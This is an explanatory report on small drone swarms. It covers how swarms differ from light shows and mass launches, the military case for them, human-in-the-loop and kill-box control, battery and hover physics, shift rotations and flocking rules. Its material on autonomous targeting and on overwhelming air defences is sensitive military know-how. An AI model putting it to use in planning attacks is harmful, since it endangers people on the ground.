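# Swarms of small autonomous drones: what they can do, how long they can fly, and how they can fail

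## What counts as a swarm, and why armed forces want one

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information in flight and adjust their actions to one another, without a person steering each one. Civilian researchers hope to use swarms to map wildfires, search for missing people and plant seeds. Armed forces want them to watch the ground and attack targets on it. News reports also use the word for any large number of drones in the air at once, and many claims about what swarms can already do are based on that looser meaning.

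### The aircraft

Most small drones have four rotors, each with its own electric motor. A small computer, the autopilot, reads motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the aircraft level or tilt it in the direction of travel. Such a quadcopter can hover and take off from a doorstep, but its motors must support its full weight throughout the flight. A drone with wings gets its lift from moving forward, so it flies much longer on the same battery but usually cannot hover. A satellite positioning receiver gives the autopilot its position. A camera provides images to the person on the ground and, increasingly, to software on board. One radio link carries commands up and video down. In a swarm, the drones usually also exchange messages by radio.

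These parts are all ordinary. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* traces small electric drones to universities and small companies in the early 2000s. It attributes their later spread to the denser batteries, better cameras and microelectronics, and faster radio links that came from smartphone technology.

The US Department of Defense sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by take-off weight, altitude and speed, and "small" normally means the two lightest groups, under 55 pounds (25 kg). Even that word slips. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) points out, the same department's policy on defending against small drones covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds. Within the 25 kg limit the US Army buys by the size of the unit that will carry the drone, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed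 Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026) lists what it asks for:

| Who uses it | Weight limit | Flight time required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 0.33 lb (150 g) | at least 15 minutes | Black Hornet |
| Platoon | 5 lb (2.3 kg) | 30 minutes | Skydio X10D |
| Battalion | 55 lb (25 kg) | 5–10 hours | P550 |

These are requirements, not measured flight times. Platoons are also due to get first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using the onboard camera, often straight into the target. The Army's set has two larger and four smaller FPV drones, with interchangeable payloads.

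### Light shows, mass launches and swarms

Whether ten drones are a swarm depends on what information they exchange in flight, not on how many there are. An easy way to check is to remove one and see what the other nine do.

The drones in a light show do not respond to one another. Each follows a path that a computer worked out before take-off, so if one fails, the others do not fill the gap and the picture has a dark spot.

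In a mass launch, each drone has its own mission and carries on with it if others are lost. The best-known case is Russia's raids on Ukraine with the Shahed, a long-range attack drone far heavier than 25 kg. The raids mix armed drones with decoys and vary routes and altitudes to overload air defences. But the Ukrainian military site Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds share out targets or regroup after losses. If defenders shoot one down, its target survives unless the planners had already sent a second drone to it. Some of the decoys may relay radio signals for the other drones, which Militarnyi treats only as a building block for something more capable.

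Suppose a swarm of ten drones is searching a valley, one strip each, and every drone broadcasts its position, its remaining battery and the strip it is working on. If one stops broadcasting, its neighbours divide its strip between them and extend their own routes, without anyone on the ground having to notice the loss or issue an order.

Some real systems are hard to classify. Russia's V2U attack drones have coloured wings that show which target each should take, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange drone takes over its target. This passes the test because the drones reassign targets in flight, though the only signal between them is a colour seen through a camera. The method is also fragile,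 because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same.

### Why reports call all of them swarms

NATO had no agreed definition of a swarm when Haider and Schmidt (2022), two officers at a NATO-linked air power centre, wrote *Defining the Swarm*. A developer cares how the drones coordinate, while a commander using them cares about capabilities and control. Someone defending against them cares how many are coming and what they seem to be doing, and cannot see whether the drones are exchanging messages or following a plan loaded beforehand. Haider and Schmidt therefore advised treating any group that seems to operate together as a swarm until proven otherwise. They proposed a definition based on visible behaviour, in which a swarm is a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This is sensible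 for an air-defence crew but nearly useless as a guide to what the technology can do, since a drone light show would qualify.

Official usage is just as broad. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, defines a swarm as three or more drones that cooperate with limited human attention. It lists control methods such as pre-programmed flight paths, central control and control shared among the drones, and gives aerial light displays as a current use.

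Sources disagree on whether Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, was a swarm attack. Ukraine used 117 FPV drones, which its agents had positioned deep inside Russia. Militarnyi says the drones did not act as a collective at all, and credits the result to eighteen months of planning. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the attack "swarm-like" because autopilot and machine-vision software helped fly the drones. Militarnyi's view fits the test above better, because software that helps one drone fly does not coordinate it with others. RUSI is itself uneasy with the word "swarm" and would rather describe current technology as "single operator, multi-platform". It also notes that some visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan come from light shows that are wholly pre-programmed.

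In a mesh radio network, each drone relays signals for the others. People often mistake this for a swarm, the head of a Ukrainian defence company told 24 Канал's *Рой дронов против россиян*. The mesh carries messages between the drones but doesn't determine what they do with them.

The narrowest definition of a swarm comes from Serhii Kupriienko, co-founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm whose coordination software has been used in combat. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that he reserves the word for a group in which every drone has full information about all the others and can make its own decisions, with no leader and no single part whose failure stops the rest. The technology site dev.ua quotes him as saying that running several drones from one station is different and much simpler. Kupriienko gave notice as Swarmer's chief executive on 26 July 2026 and will stay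 on the board, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Співзасновник українського Swarmer Купрієнко пішов з посади СЕО компанії*.

This is stricter than it needs to be. A starling in a flock does not keep track of every other bird, so the animals that gave the idea its name would not qualify. Kupriienko's definition does rule out nearly everything that headlines wrongly call a swarm. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) makes the same point for general readers, that drones form a swarm by working together, whatever their number. Kupriienko also sells the product. His company, Swarmer, listed on Nasdaq in March 2026 after a year with revenue of about $310,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine, and investors were buying what the software might become. That doesn't count against his definition, but it is a reason to treat the firm's claims about performance with care.

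### Four tasks, and where the person comes in

The word "autonomous" causes as much confusion as "swarm", mostly because it covers four tasks that engineers can automate separately: flying the aircraft, coordinating it with others, finding a target, and deciding to attack.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, automates the first two. The Straits Times describes FPV drones that navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. Swarmer's software once had a similar limit. Kupriienko told dev.ua that it did not yet use automatic target recognition, so the drones could divide up work but could not tell a tank from a tractor.

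He has since described a more ambitious, hypothetical mission in which ten drones go to a marked area containing tanks or jamming equipment, with orders to find and strike them. He compares this to what NATO calls a "kill box". The person who sets the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are in the area, as with rocket artillery. The drones work within priorities fixed in advance.

| | Flying | Coordinating | Finding the target | Deciding to attack |
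|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a pilot | person | person | person | person |
| Shahed on a set route | software | none in flight | person, before launch | person, before launch |
| Pasika group | software | software | person | person |
| Kill-box scenario | software | software | software | person, in advance, for the whole area |

A semi-autonomous system can fly and coordinate unaided, but a person sets its task. That person either must approve certain actions (a "human in the loop") or can stop them but doesn't have to approve them (a "human on the loop").

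In the kill-box mission, the ten drones arrive and divide the area, and one drone's camera picks out what may be a tank. With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture back and circles until the operator approves the attack. If jamming cuts the link, there is no attack. With a human on the loop, the drone reports its target and starts its run, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator calls it off. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and several others may be starting their own runs. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can't stop the attack, and it goes ahead unless the drone has been designed to break off whenever it loses contact.

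If the person also cannot stop the attack, their only action is drawing the box. A drone that then picks out a vehicle and attacks it is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Kupriienko rejects the idea that such a system decides on its own, and his comparison with artillery has some force, because gunners also accept responsibility for an area before they fire. But the drones choose among the objects in the area, which a rocket does not do, so a person who draws the box correctly can still be wrong about which target the software will pick.

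Accounts of Swarmer's product differ on how much control people keep. The Kyiv Independent reported in September 2025 that people select the targets and authorise the strikes, which puts a human in the loop. According to Kryzhanivska, Kupriienko says an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm. Both accounts may be true if people approve an attack before it begins and cannot correct it afterwards. If Kupriienko is right, the human is on the loop in name only, but he offers the claim as an engineer's judgement, without measurements.

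### The military case

Armies give several reasons for wanting swarms, and some of them are really reasons for wanting a lot of drones.

Large numbers of drones can overwhelm a defender, who has a limited stock of interceptors and can deal with only so many targets at once. RUSI argues that dozens of drones arriving together could use up the protective charges on a Russian tank. Fixed sites have the same problem and cost more to defend. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that equipping one base with a layered set of radars, radio detectors, jammers and interceptors against small drones would cost about $74 million, plus $5 million a year. That cost multiplies with the number of bases, though an attacker needs to pick only one. Launching many drones at once gives an attacker most of this benefit, even if the drones don't coordinate. A swarm might be more efficient, since drones that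 share information can avoid hitting the same truck twice. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, sent without good planning software, have been less efficient than smaller ones.

Low unit cost makes large numbers affordable, though what counts as low depends on the buyer. The Pentagon calls an aircraft "attritable" if it is cheap enough for a commander to risk losing. In 2020 the US Air Force suggested a price of $2 million to $20 million per aircraft for that category, far more than an FPV drone costs.

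Tolerance of losses comes closer to being an advantage specific to swarms. GAO notes that a swarm can keep working when individual drones fail. The only purpose of the messages in the valley search above was to make this possible.

The strongest argument for swarms is probably that they could need fewer people. According to The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. Kupriienko told the Ukrainian site DOU, as dev.ua reported, that ten drones still needed at least ten people in 2025, and that no foreign customer would buy more than about a hundred because none had the crews. Defense One (2025) suggests that with software like his, ordinary soldiers could set the basic terms of a mission and leave the flying to the drones. The saving is easy to overstate, because the software replaces pilots but not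 the people who charge the batteries and fit the explosives. RUSI points out that each Ukrainian operator also relies on drivers, engineers, radio specialists and people who assemble the bombs.

The last reason is that a swarm can in principle watch an area continuously for longer than any one drone can fly, by sending replacements before the drones on watch run low on power. With quadcopters that fly for the 30 minutes the Army requires, watching one spot for a day takes at least 48 flights, even without allowing for travel there and back.

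The case for swarms therefore depends on three questions that evidence can settle. The first is whether the drones can coordinate outdoors despite losses, bad weather and an enemy jamming their radios. The second is whether they can stay in the air, singly or by taking turns, for as long as the task lasts. The third is whether people can remain in charge, which requires a stop button and enough time and information to know when to press it.

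## The physics of endurance: how long small drones can stay up

A battery-powered multirotor, a drone lifted by several rotors, typically flies for around 30 minutes, according to *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (Patnaik, Michel and colleagues, 2026). The US Army asks for the same flight time from its platoon quadcopters. The power a drone needs to hover depends on its weight, the area its rotors sweep and the density of the air, and batteries store little energy for their weight. Coordination software doesn't change these limits, though it can help a group of drones take turns flying.

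### The power needed to hover

A hovering drone stays up by pushing air down. It can push a lot of air slowly or a little air fast and get the same lift, but the fast option takes more energy, because the energy of moving air rises with the square of its speed. Large rotors are therefore more efficient than small ones.

The ideal power follows in a few steps. Let m be the drone's mass in kilograms and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), so that mg is its weight in newtons. Let ρ be the density of air, about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level, and A the total area that the rotors sweep, in square metres. If air passes through the rotors at speed v, then ρAv kilograms pass through every second. The air keeps accelerating below the rotors until it reaches 2v, since only at that final speed does the energy it gains match the work the rotors do. Lift equals the mass of air per second times its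 final speed:

mg = ρAv × 2v = 2ρAv²

This gives v = √(mg / 2ρA). Power is force times speed, so

P = mg × v = (mg)^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A 1 kg drone with four 10-inch rotors has a total rotor area of 0.203 m². When it hovers, air passes through the rotors at 4.4 m/s, and the ideal power is about 44 W.

Real drones need roughly twice that, because they lose power to drag on the blades and heat in the motors. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) gives typical propellers a figure of merit (ideal power divided by actual power) of 0.5 to 0.7. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza also measured 44 combinations of motor and propeller, and adopted 75% as the motor efficiency of a well-matched pair in normal use. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.75 gives an overall efficiency of 45%. At a slightly generous 50%, the 1 kg drone draws 87 W.

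Suppose the battery makes up 300 g of that kilogram and stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram. It then holds 60 Wh, of which the drone can use 48 Wh if it lands with a fifth in reserve. At 87 W, that lasts 33 minutes. At 45% efficiency, it would last 30 minutes.

The formula also works on a real aircraft. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's research quadcopter weighs 752 g and has 5.1-inch propellers. The formula gives an ideal power of 56 W, or 124 W at 45% efficiency, which is close to the roughly 130 W the drone needs. The drone is a quarter lighter than the one in the example but uses about 50% more power, because its rotors sweep only about a quarter of the area. Power per kilogram rises with the square root of the disc loading, which is the weight carried per square metre of rotor area. Doubling the rotor area at the same weight cuts power by 29%. *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017), which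 describes a petrol-engined quadcopter, likewise recommends as much rotor area as possible. However, a drone with more rotor area is harder to carry and may not fit through a doorway.

Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza turned their model into a pen-and-paper method and compared its results with manufacturers' flight times for six commercial drones:

| Drone | Mass | Manufacturer's flight time | Calculated |
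|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio 2 | 0.78 kg | 23 min | 26 min |
| DJI Mavic 3 | 0.90 kg | 46 min | 48 min |
| Parrot Anafi AI | 0.90 kg | 32 min | 31 min |
| DJI Mavic 2 | 0.91 kg | 31 min | 33 min |
| DJI Matrice 200 | 6.14 kg | 24 min | 23 min |
| DJI Matrice 600 Pro | 15.5 kg | 18 min | 18 min |

The match is good, but it doesn't show how long a soldier's drone will fly in a cold wind, because the calculation assumes still air and leaves out take-off and landing, and manufacturers choose their own test conditions. The calculated times also assume slow forward flight. This takes about 9% less power than hovering because rotors produce more lift when air flows across them, so a drone will stay up longer if it circles slowly than if it hovers.

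In the formula, hover power grows with mass to the power of 1.5, so doubling the mass multiplies the power by 2.8. Patnaik and colleagues found the same exponent in forward flight. They showed mathematically that a multirotor's most economical speed grows with the square root of its mass, and that the energy it uses per metre at that speed grows in proportion to its mass. Power is the product of the two, so it grows with mass to the power of 1.5. Flight tests with different payloads on two multirotors supported the result. In their simulations, raising the mass from 8 to 16 kg increased the most economical speed from 14 to 20 m/s, so a drone with a heavy payload should fly faster to save energy, which pilots may not expect.

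### Why a bigger battery stops helping

A drone's stored energy grows in proportion to its battery's mass, but the power it needs to fly grows faster than its total mass. If the battery weighs b and everything else weighs m₀, flight time is proportional to b / (m₀ + b)^1.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 2m₀, so flight time peaks when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else, as Jain and Mueller showed in *Flying batteries* (2019). This ratio doesn't depend on the quality of the battery or motors, provided the rotors and frame don't change.

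The drone in the example weighs 700 g without its battery:

| Battery | Total mass | Hover power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g | 1.0 kg | 87 W | 33 min |
| 700 g | 1.4 kg | 145 W | 47 min |
| 1,400 g | 2.1 kg | 265 W | 51 min |
| 2,100 g | 2.8 kg | 409 W | 49 min |

Increasing the battery from 700 g to 1,400 g adds four minutes, and any battery heavier than that shortens the flight. Designers usually stay well below 1,400 g, because at that point the frame and motors would have to carry a battery twice their own weight.

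Most multirotors can't lift that much anyway. Their payload is usually no more than their own weight, according to a Military Times report on the Lift Challenge, a contest that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2026. DARPA wanted a drone that could lift four times its weight, but none did so in a scored run. The winner, AVIDrone's electric helicopter Katana, weighs 29.3 pounds (13 kg) and carried 112.4 pounds (51 kg), or 3.84 times its weight, for about five nautical miles. A DefendTex machine lifted 9.63 times its weight but did not complete a scored run.

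A drone that can lift a heavy load may not be able to hover with it for long. The Katana weighs 4.84 times as much loaded as empty. If its rotors are equally efficient in both cases, hovering loaded takes about 10.6 times the power, so the same battery lasts less than a tenth as long.

Enlarging the rotors can extend endurance beyond the values in the table. If rotor area grows in proportion to weight, power stays at 87 W per kilogram and extra battery always adds a little flight time. But at that disc loading, even an imaginary drone made entirely of battery would hover for only about 110 minutes.

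Jain and Mueller got past the limit by letting the drone shed its empty batteries. Their main quadcopter weighed 820 g and had a small landing platform on top. A second quadcopter, weighing 320 g and carrying a spare battery, landed on the platform and powered the main drone through metal contacts. When the spare battery ran out, the second quadcopter left and another took its place. The main drone used its own battery only during these changeovers. It hovered for 57 minutes, compared with 12 on its own. This was 2.2 times the theoretical limit for that aircraft with any battery. The test took place indoors, where a motion-capture system tracked both drones, and people changed the spare batteries on the ground. Some landings failed to make electrical contact. Wind would make docking much harder, since the upper drone had to come within 2 cm of the centre of the platform before dropping onto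 it.

### Why very small drones do worse

The smallest drones usually fly for only minutes, even though in theory shrinking a drone should reduce the power it needs per kilogram. A drone a tenth of the size in every dimension has a thousandth of the mass and a hundredth of the rotor area, so its disc loading falls by a factor of ten and its ideal power per kilogram falls by a factor of about three.

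One reason is the viscosity of air. Friction matters more for a small, slow blade than for a large, fast one, so the small blade produces less lift for the same drag. The Reynolds number measures inertia relative to friction, and Abidali, Agha and colleagues (2024) note in *Development of a solar powered multirotor micro aerial vehicle* that the ratio of lift to drag drops sharply when this number is below about 100,000. Small rotors often have a figure of merit below 50%, according to *Wing-Rotor Aerodynamic Interactions in Small UAVs During Hover and Cruise* (2026). The propeller in that study, tested next to a wing, reached at most 42.8%.

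Electromagnetic motors also lose efficiency as they shrink. In robots that weigh less than a gram, engineers replace them with materials that bend or stretch under high voltage to flap a pair of wings. Producing that voltage from a tiny battery wastes energy. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 984 mg robot built at China's National University of Defense Technology. Its circuit converts 3.7 V to a 210 V alternating signal at about 45% efficiency, so more than half of the battery's energy is lost before it reaches the wings. The battery and circuit also make up over half of the robot's weight.

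The effect shows up in the power needed per kilogram:

| Flyer | Mass | Power in flight | Power per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter from the example | 1 kg | 87 W (calculated) | 87 W |
| Solar-rechargeable quadcopter, Abidali and colleagues | 71 g | about 12 W | 170 W |
| Flapping robot, Lu and colleagues | 0.98 g | 0.4 W | 410 W |

Lu and colleagues' robot flew for more than 240 seconds on its own battery, while most earlier robots of its size flew for less than a second without an external power supply. During that flight it rose to the laboratory ceiling and stayed there. When the robot had to hold a set height using its own sensor, its power use rose to about 634 mW, and battery tests put its endurance at roughly 125 seconds. The shorter time is more useful because a drone has to control its height to do most tasks.

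*Acrobatics at the insect-scale*, by Kim, Hsiao and colleagues at MIT, reports a longer flight, a 1,000-second hover by a 750 mg robot. Most earlier robots below a gram flew for less than 10 seconds. But this robot took its power and control commands from equipment on the ground, so the flight tested its resistance to wear, the other limit on flight time at this scale. The wings beat 330 times a second. In bench tests, a hinge of the old design began to fail after about 200 seconds and tore within four wingbeats. The new hinge spreads the stress along the whole wing and showed no damage after 1,500 seconds of flight. Based on the team's measurement of lift per watt, the robot needs about 0.78 W to stay up, or more than 1,000 W per kilogram. No existing battery of suitable weight could keep it flying for 1,000 seconds.

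Somewhat larger robots can fly longer. Phan, Aurecianus and colleagues (2020) kept a 15.8 g robot hovering for 8.8 minutes on its battery in *Towards the Long-Endurance Flight of an Insect-Inspired ... Flying Robot*. Flyers under 10 g commonly stay up for less than 10 minutes, according to Nature Asia (2024). Swarms of battery-powered robot insects that can patrol for hours are a long way off.

### Why wings last longer

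A wing also holds an aircraft up by pushing air down, but it moves forward into fresh air all the time. It can therefore push a large mass of air gently, without needing huge rotors. *The promise of energy-efficient battery-powered urban aircraft* sets the two cases side by side. In level flight, the power a winged aircraft needs is

P = mgV / (L/D)

divided by the efficiency of its motor and propeller. V is the speed and L/D the ratio of lift to drag.

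A 1 kg aircraft flying at 15 m/s with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 needs about 15 W in the ideal case and 29 W at 50% efficiency. With the battery from the example, it stays up for 98 minutes, three times as long as the quadcopter. If half of its weight is battery, its lift-to-drag ratio is 15 and its propulsion is 70% efficient, it flies for 5.7 hours. That is far longer than a battery quadcopter can fly, and within the 5 to 10 hours the US Army requires of its battalion drones.

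A winged aircraft can't hover, so it has to circle over whatever it is watching, and it can't look through a window or wait behind a wall. Unless it has extra rotors for vertical take-off, it also needs a catapult, someone to throw it or a clear strip of ground.

### Keeping a group up by taking turns

How many drones a group needs to keep watch in shifts depends on the share of its time each drone spends on station. One full cycle lasts T_f + T_c, where T_f is the flight time and T_c the turnaround on the ground. If the trip takes τ each way, the drone is on station for T_f − 2τ of that cycle. To keep k drones on station, the group needs

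n = k(T_f + T_c) / (T_f − 2τ)

Suppose a swarm must keep ten drones on station, and each drone can fly for 30 minutes but spends 5 minutes travelling each way. Each flight then provides 20 minutes on station. If recharging takes an hour, the swarm needs 45 drones. If someone swaps the battery in 3 minutes, it needs 17. In both cases, a new drone must relieve each of the ten every 20 minutes, which means 720 flights a day.

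| Flight time | Trip each way | Drones with 60-min recharge | Drones with 3-min swap | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 5 min | 45 | 17 | 720 |
| 30 min | 10 min | 90 | 33 | 1,440 |
| 100 min (winged) | 5 min | 18 | 12 | 160 |

Distance is a bigger problem than slow charging. Doubling the trip from 5 to 10 minutes doubles the number of drones needed, and with a 15-minute trip no number is enough, because each drone would have to turn back on arrival. This is why a launcher near the target, such as a shipping container or a carrier aircraft, is so useful to an army with short-range drones.

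Wind has a similar effect. A drone that flies at 10 m/s covers 3 km in 5 minutes in still air. Against a 5 m/s wind, the outward trip takes 10 minutes, and the return with the wind takes a little over 3. The time on station falls to less than 17 minutes, so the group needs 864 flights a day and, with recharging, 54 drones.

The battery-swap case needs only 17 drones, but it also needs many batteries and a lot of labor. Each battery takes an hour to charge after a half-hour flight, so the unit must own at least 45 of them. Swapping 720 batteries a day at 3 minutes each takes 36 hours of work, which requires two people on duty around the clock and a larger staff to cover shifts. The electricity demand is modest, at about 31 kWh a day before charging losses. The formula also leaves out spares. If a tenth of the drones are always under repair, 17 becomes 19 and 45 becomes 50. With 720 landings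 a day, even rare accidents become more likely.

In calm weather, the drones could follow this rotation on a timetable without coordinating with each other. Coordination is useful when something goes wrong. For example, a drone whose battery is draining too fast can call for its replacement early.

### Other ways to stay up

Better battery cells are the simplest improvement, because flight time rises in proportion to the energy they store. At 400 Wh/kg, the drone in the example would fly for 66 minutes. The example assumed 200 Wh/kg, and many drones today use batteries well below that. The main battery in Jain and Mueller's quadcopter held about 24 Wh in 190 g, or 130 Wh/kg, and the one in Lu and colleagues' tiny robot held about 105 Wh/kg. A drone battery must also deliver its energy quickly. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza tested ten batteries and found that usable capacity shrinks as the power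 drawn increases. A cell with a high energy density suits a drone that empties it over half an hour or more, but it may be useless in an FPV attack drone that needs bursts of full power.

Petrol holds far more energy than batteries of the same weight. The 2.5 litres that *Towards Long-endurance Flight* assumes for its quadcopter contain about 22 kWh of heat. Even if the engine turns only 15% of that into useful work, it would take roughly 17 kg of batteries at 200 Wh/kg to store the same amount of energy. The aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, while an empty battery weighs as much as a full one. But a petrol engine can't change speed fast enough to balance a quadcopter, so the design adjusts the angle of the blades, which adds moving parts that can break. A hybrid avoids this by using the engine to run a generator for ordinary electric motors, but it weighs more and loses energy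 in conversion. Both designs are louder and hotter than a battery-powered drone, which makes them easier to find.

Fuel cells make electricity from hydrogen with less noise than combustion engines. Hydrogen contains about 33 kWh per kilogram, but the pressure tank usually weighs many times more than the gas in it, which makes hydrogen impractical for the smallest drones. Fuel cells also produce little power for their weight, so a drone that uses them normally carries a battery for take-off and climbing. Soldiers using these drones would also have to bring hydrogen to the front.

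A drone's size limits how much solar power it can collect. In full sun, the commercial cells that Abidali and colleagues used produce about 219 W per square metre. The 1 kg quadcopter would need 0.40 m² of them, twice the area of its rotors, and a panel over the rotors would block their airflow. Abidali and colleagues built five prototypes without batteries, and none could fly. Their eighth prototype, a 71 g quadcopter with a battery, flew for 3.5 minutes and then took about 68 minutes to recharge in full sun. By the rotation formula, keeping one of these in the air continuously would take 21 of them, even if they had no distance to travel and the sky stayed clear. The quadcopter is better suited to waiting, since it can sleep for 38 days without sunlight.

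The 4.21 g CoulombFly, which has a 10 cm propeller, has flown on sunlight alone. Its electrostatic motor wastes less energy as heat because it uses high voltage and very little current. The CoulombFly needs less than 0.6 W and flew for an hour without losing performance, Nature Asia reported. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* reports that Harvard's RoboBee, a flapping robot that weighs 259 mg with its solar cells and electronics, needed light about three times as strong as sunlight. Neither would work at night or under a cloud. The 1 kg winged aircraft needs only 0.13 m² of cells in full sun, which could fit on its wings, but it would need 2.2 kg of batteries for twelve hours of darkness. Aircraft that fly through the night on stored solar energy need long wings and very light structures, and tend to be much bigger.

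Perching may be the best option for surveillance. A drone that lands on a roof and switches off its motors needs power only for its camera, radio and computer. If these use 5 W, the quadcopter from the example could fly 5 minutes to the roof, watch for 6.7 hours and fly back. If it hovered instead, it could watch for 23 minutes. Keeping a drone on each of ten roofs for 24 hours would take about 36 flights, compared with more than 600 if the drones hovered. In 2016, researchers got a RoboBee to cling to the underside of an overhang with an electrostatic pad that could be switched on and off, though the robot drew its power through a thin wire. A perch with the right view can be hard to find. A drone on a roof is also easy to steal or shoot, and it can't follow a truck that drives away.

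A tether supplies power from the ground, which removes the battery limit. The cable must be thin because the drone has to lift it, and thin wires have high resistance. High voltage reduces the loss because it delivers the same power with less current, and the loss in a wire depends on the square of the current. A 50-metre cable with about 45 g of copper has a resistance of 34 ohms. Supplying the drone's 87 W at 12 V takes 7 amps, which would waste well over 1,000 W in the cable. At 400 V, the current is about 0.2 amps and the loss is less than 2 W. The drone needs a converter to bring the voltage down again, but it can leave most of its battery behind. Wear and weather then limit how long it stays up. Tethers suit a single lookout or radio relay, but not a swarm, whose drones would soon tangle their cables.

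Power beaming replaces the cable with a laser or a radio beam. So far, a 1.8 g flapping robot has taken off on radio power and a lighter one on laser power, but these flights lasted less than a second, according to Lu and colleagues. Beams spread with distance, so powering an 87 W drone a kilometre away would take a large transmitter, or a laser that is dangerous to anyone who looks into it. The beam also has to follow the drone without interruption, and each drone in a swarm would need its own share of the power.

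Automatic charging boxes are already on the market. The drone lands in a weatherproof box, charges through contacts and takes off again. Police forces and mines use them for patrols and surveys. RocketDNA, which operates such boxes at mines, reports more than 8,000 flights in a year, with 150 to 200 per box each month, or five to seven a day. With a half-hour flight and an hour's charging, a box could in principle manage 16 flights a day, and 45 boxes could keep ten drones on station. At the pace RocketDNA reports, it would take more than 100 boxes, although its customers may not have wanted more flights. The boxes are also fixed, fairly conspicuous and full of expensive equipment, so they suit a mine better than a site within range of enemy artillery.

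## The theory of coordination: rules, messages and their limits

Whether the drones in a swarm act as a group depends on the rules each one follows and the messages it receives from the others. Mathematicians have proved that such rules can work without a leader, but three of the assumptions behind the proofs often fail outdoors: that messages arrive instantly, that each drone can determine its exact position, and that no drone sends false information.

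### Three rules for a flock

The best-known rules come from computer animation. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes a way to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. Each simulated bird follows three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Engineers usually call these separation, alignment and cohesion.

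Each rule can be written as a change to a drone's velocity. Let the drone have position p and velocity v, let a neighbour have position pⱼ, and let p̄ and v̄ be the average position and velocity of all its neighbours. Then

separation = k₁ × the sum over neighbours of (p − pⱼ) / |p − pⱼ|²

alignment = k₂ × (v̄ − v)

cohesion = k₃ × (p̄ − p)

The drone adds the three terms to its current velocity, up to its maximum speed. The designer chooses the gains k₁, k₂ and k₃ to make each rule stronger or weaker.

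Suppose a drone is flying north at 8 m/s. One neighbour is 4 m to its east and another is 20 m ahead, and both are flying north at 10 m/s. The gains are 8 for separation, 0.5 for alignment and 0.1 for cohesion. Separation adds 2 m/s west and 0.4 m/s south to the drone's velocity. Alignment adds 1 m/s north. Cohesion pulls the drone towards the midpoint between its neighbours, adding 1 m/s north and 0.2 m/s east. The drone now flies north at 9.6 m/s and west at 1.8 m/s, which brings it closer to its neighbours' speed and moves it away from the nearer one.

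The restriction to nearby birds turned out to be essential. In an early version of Reynolds's program, the birds steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a widely scattered flock would converge on one point all at once. When each bird responded only to those around it, the flock could split to pass an obstacle. Responding only to neighbours also reduces computation. If every bird considers every other bird, a flock ten times as large takes a hundred times as much work in total, whereas a bird that considers only a few neighbours has the same workload however large the flock grows.

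Reynolds also found that adding the terms together can fail. If one rule steers a bird left to avoid a wall and another steers it right, they cancel and the bird flies into the wall. He therefore set a fixed limit on the total acceleration the rules could give each bird and allocated it to the most urgent rule first.

Reynolds's birds read each other's exact positions from a database, and he judged the result mainly by whether it looked like a flock. Machado, Verdoucq and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Choreography Made Simple*, offer proofs for a similar method. Each drone adds four velocity terms, which move it along a path, pull it towards the path, keep it in step with its neighbours and push it away from any drone closer than 5 m. They proved that drones which start more than 1 m apart stay at least 1 m apart. They also proved that the drones settle into formation if the term that pushes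 them apart is left out. They have no complete proof that the drones will settle into formation and keep their distance at the same time.

In the proof that the drones won't collide, each drone is a point that can adopt any velocity immediately, and the speed at which two drones move apart grows without limit as the gap between them shrinks to 1 m. Real drones have a top speed and can't stop instantly. Machado and colleagues capped the speed at 2.5 m/s when they flew five drones.

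### How much space a drone needs

The safe distance between two drones follows from school mechanics. Suppose they are flying straight at each other at speed v. Each covers a distance vτ before it reacts, where τ is the reaction delay, and then v²/2a while it brakes at a rate a. Each may also be up to ε metres from its reported position. To avoid touching, they must begin at least

d = 2(vτ + v²/2a) + 2ε

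apart. This is the distance between their centres, so the width of a drone comes on top.

With a reaction delay of 0.2 s, braking of 5 m/s² and a position error of 1.5 m, the drones must stay 27 m apart at 10 m/s but only 6 m apart at 3 m/s. Braking accounts for most of the difference, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A layer of air 100 m by 100 m has room for about 280 drones at 3 m/s and about 14 at 10 m/s.

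| | Spacing at 3 m/s | Spacing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delay 0.2 s, position error 1.5 m | 6 m | 27 m |
| Delay 0.2 s, position error 5 m | 13 m | 34 m |
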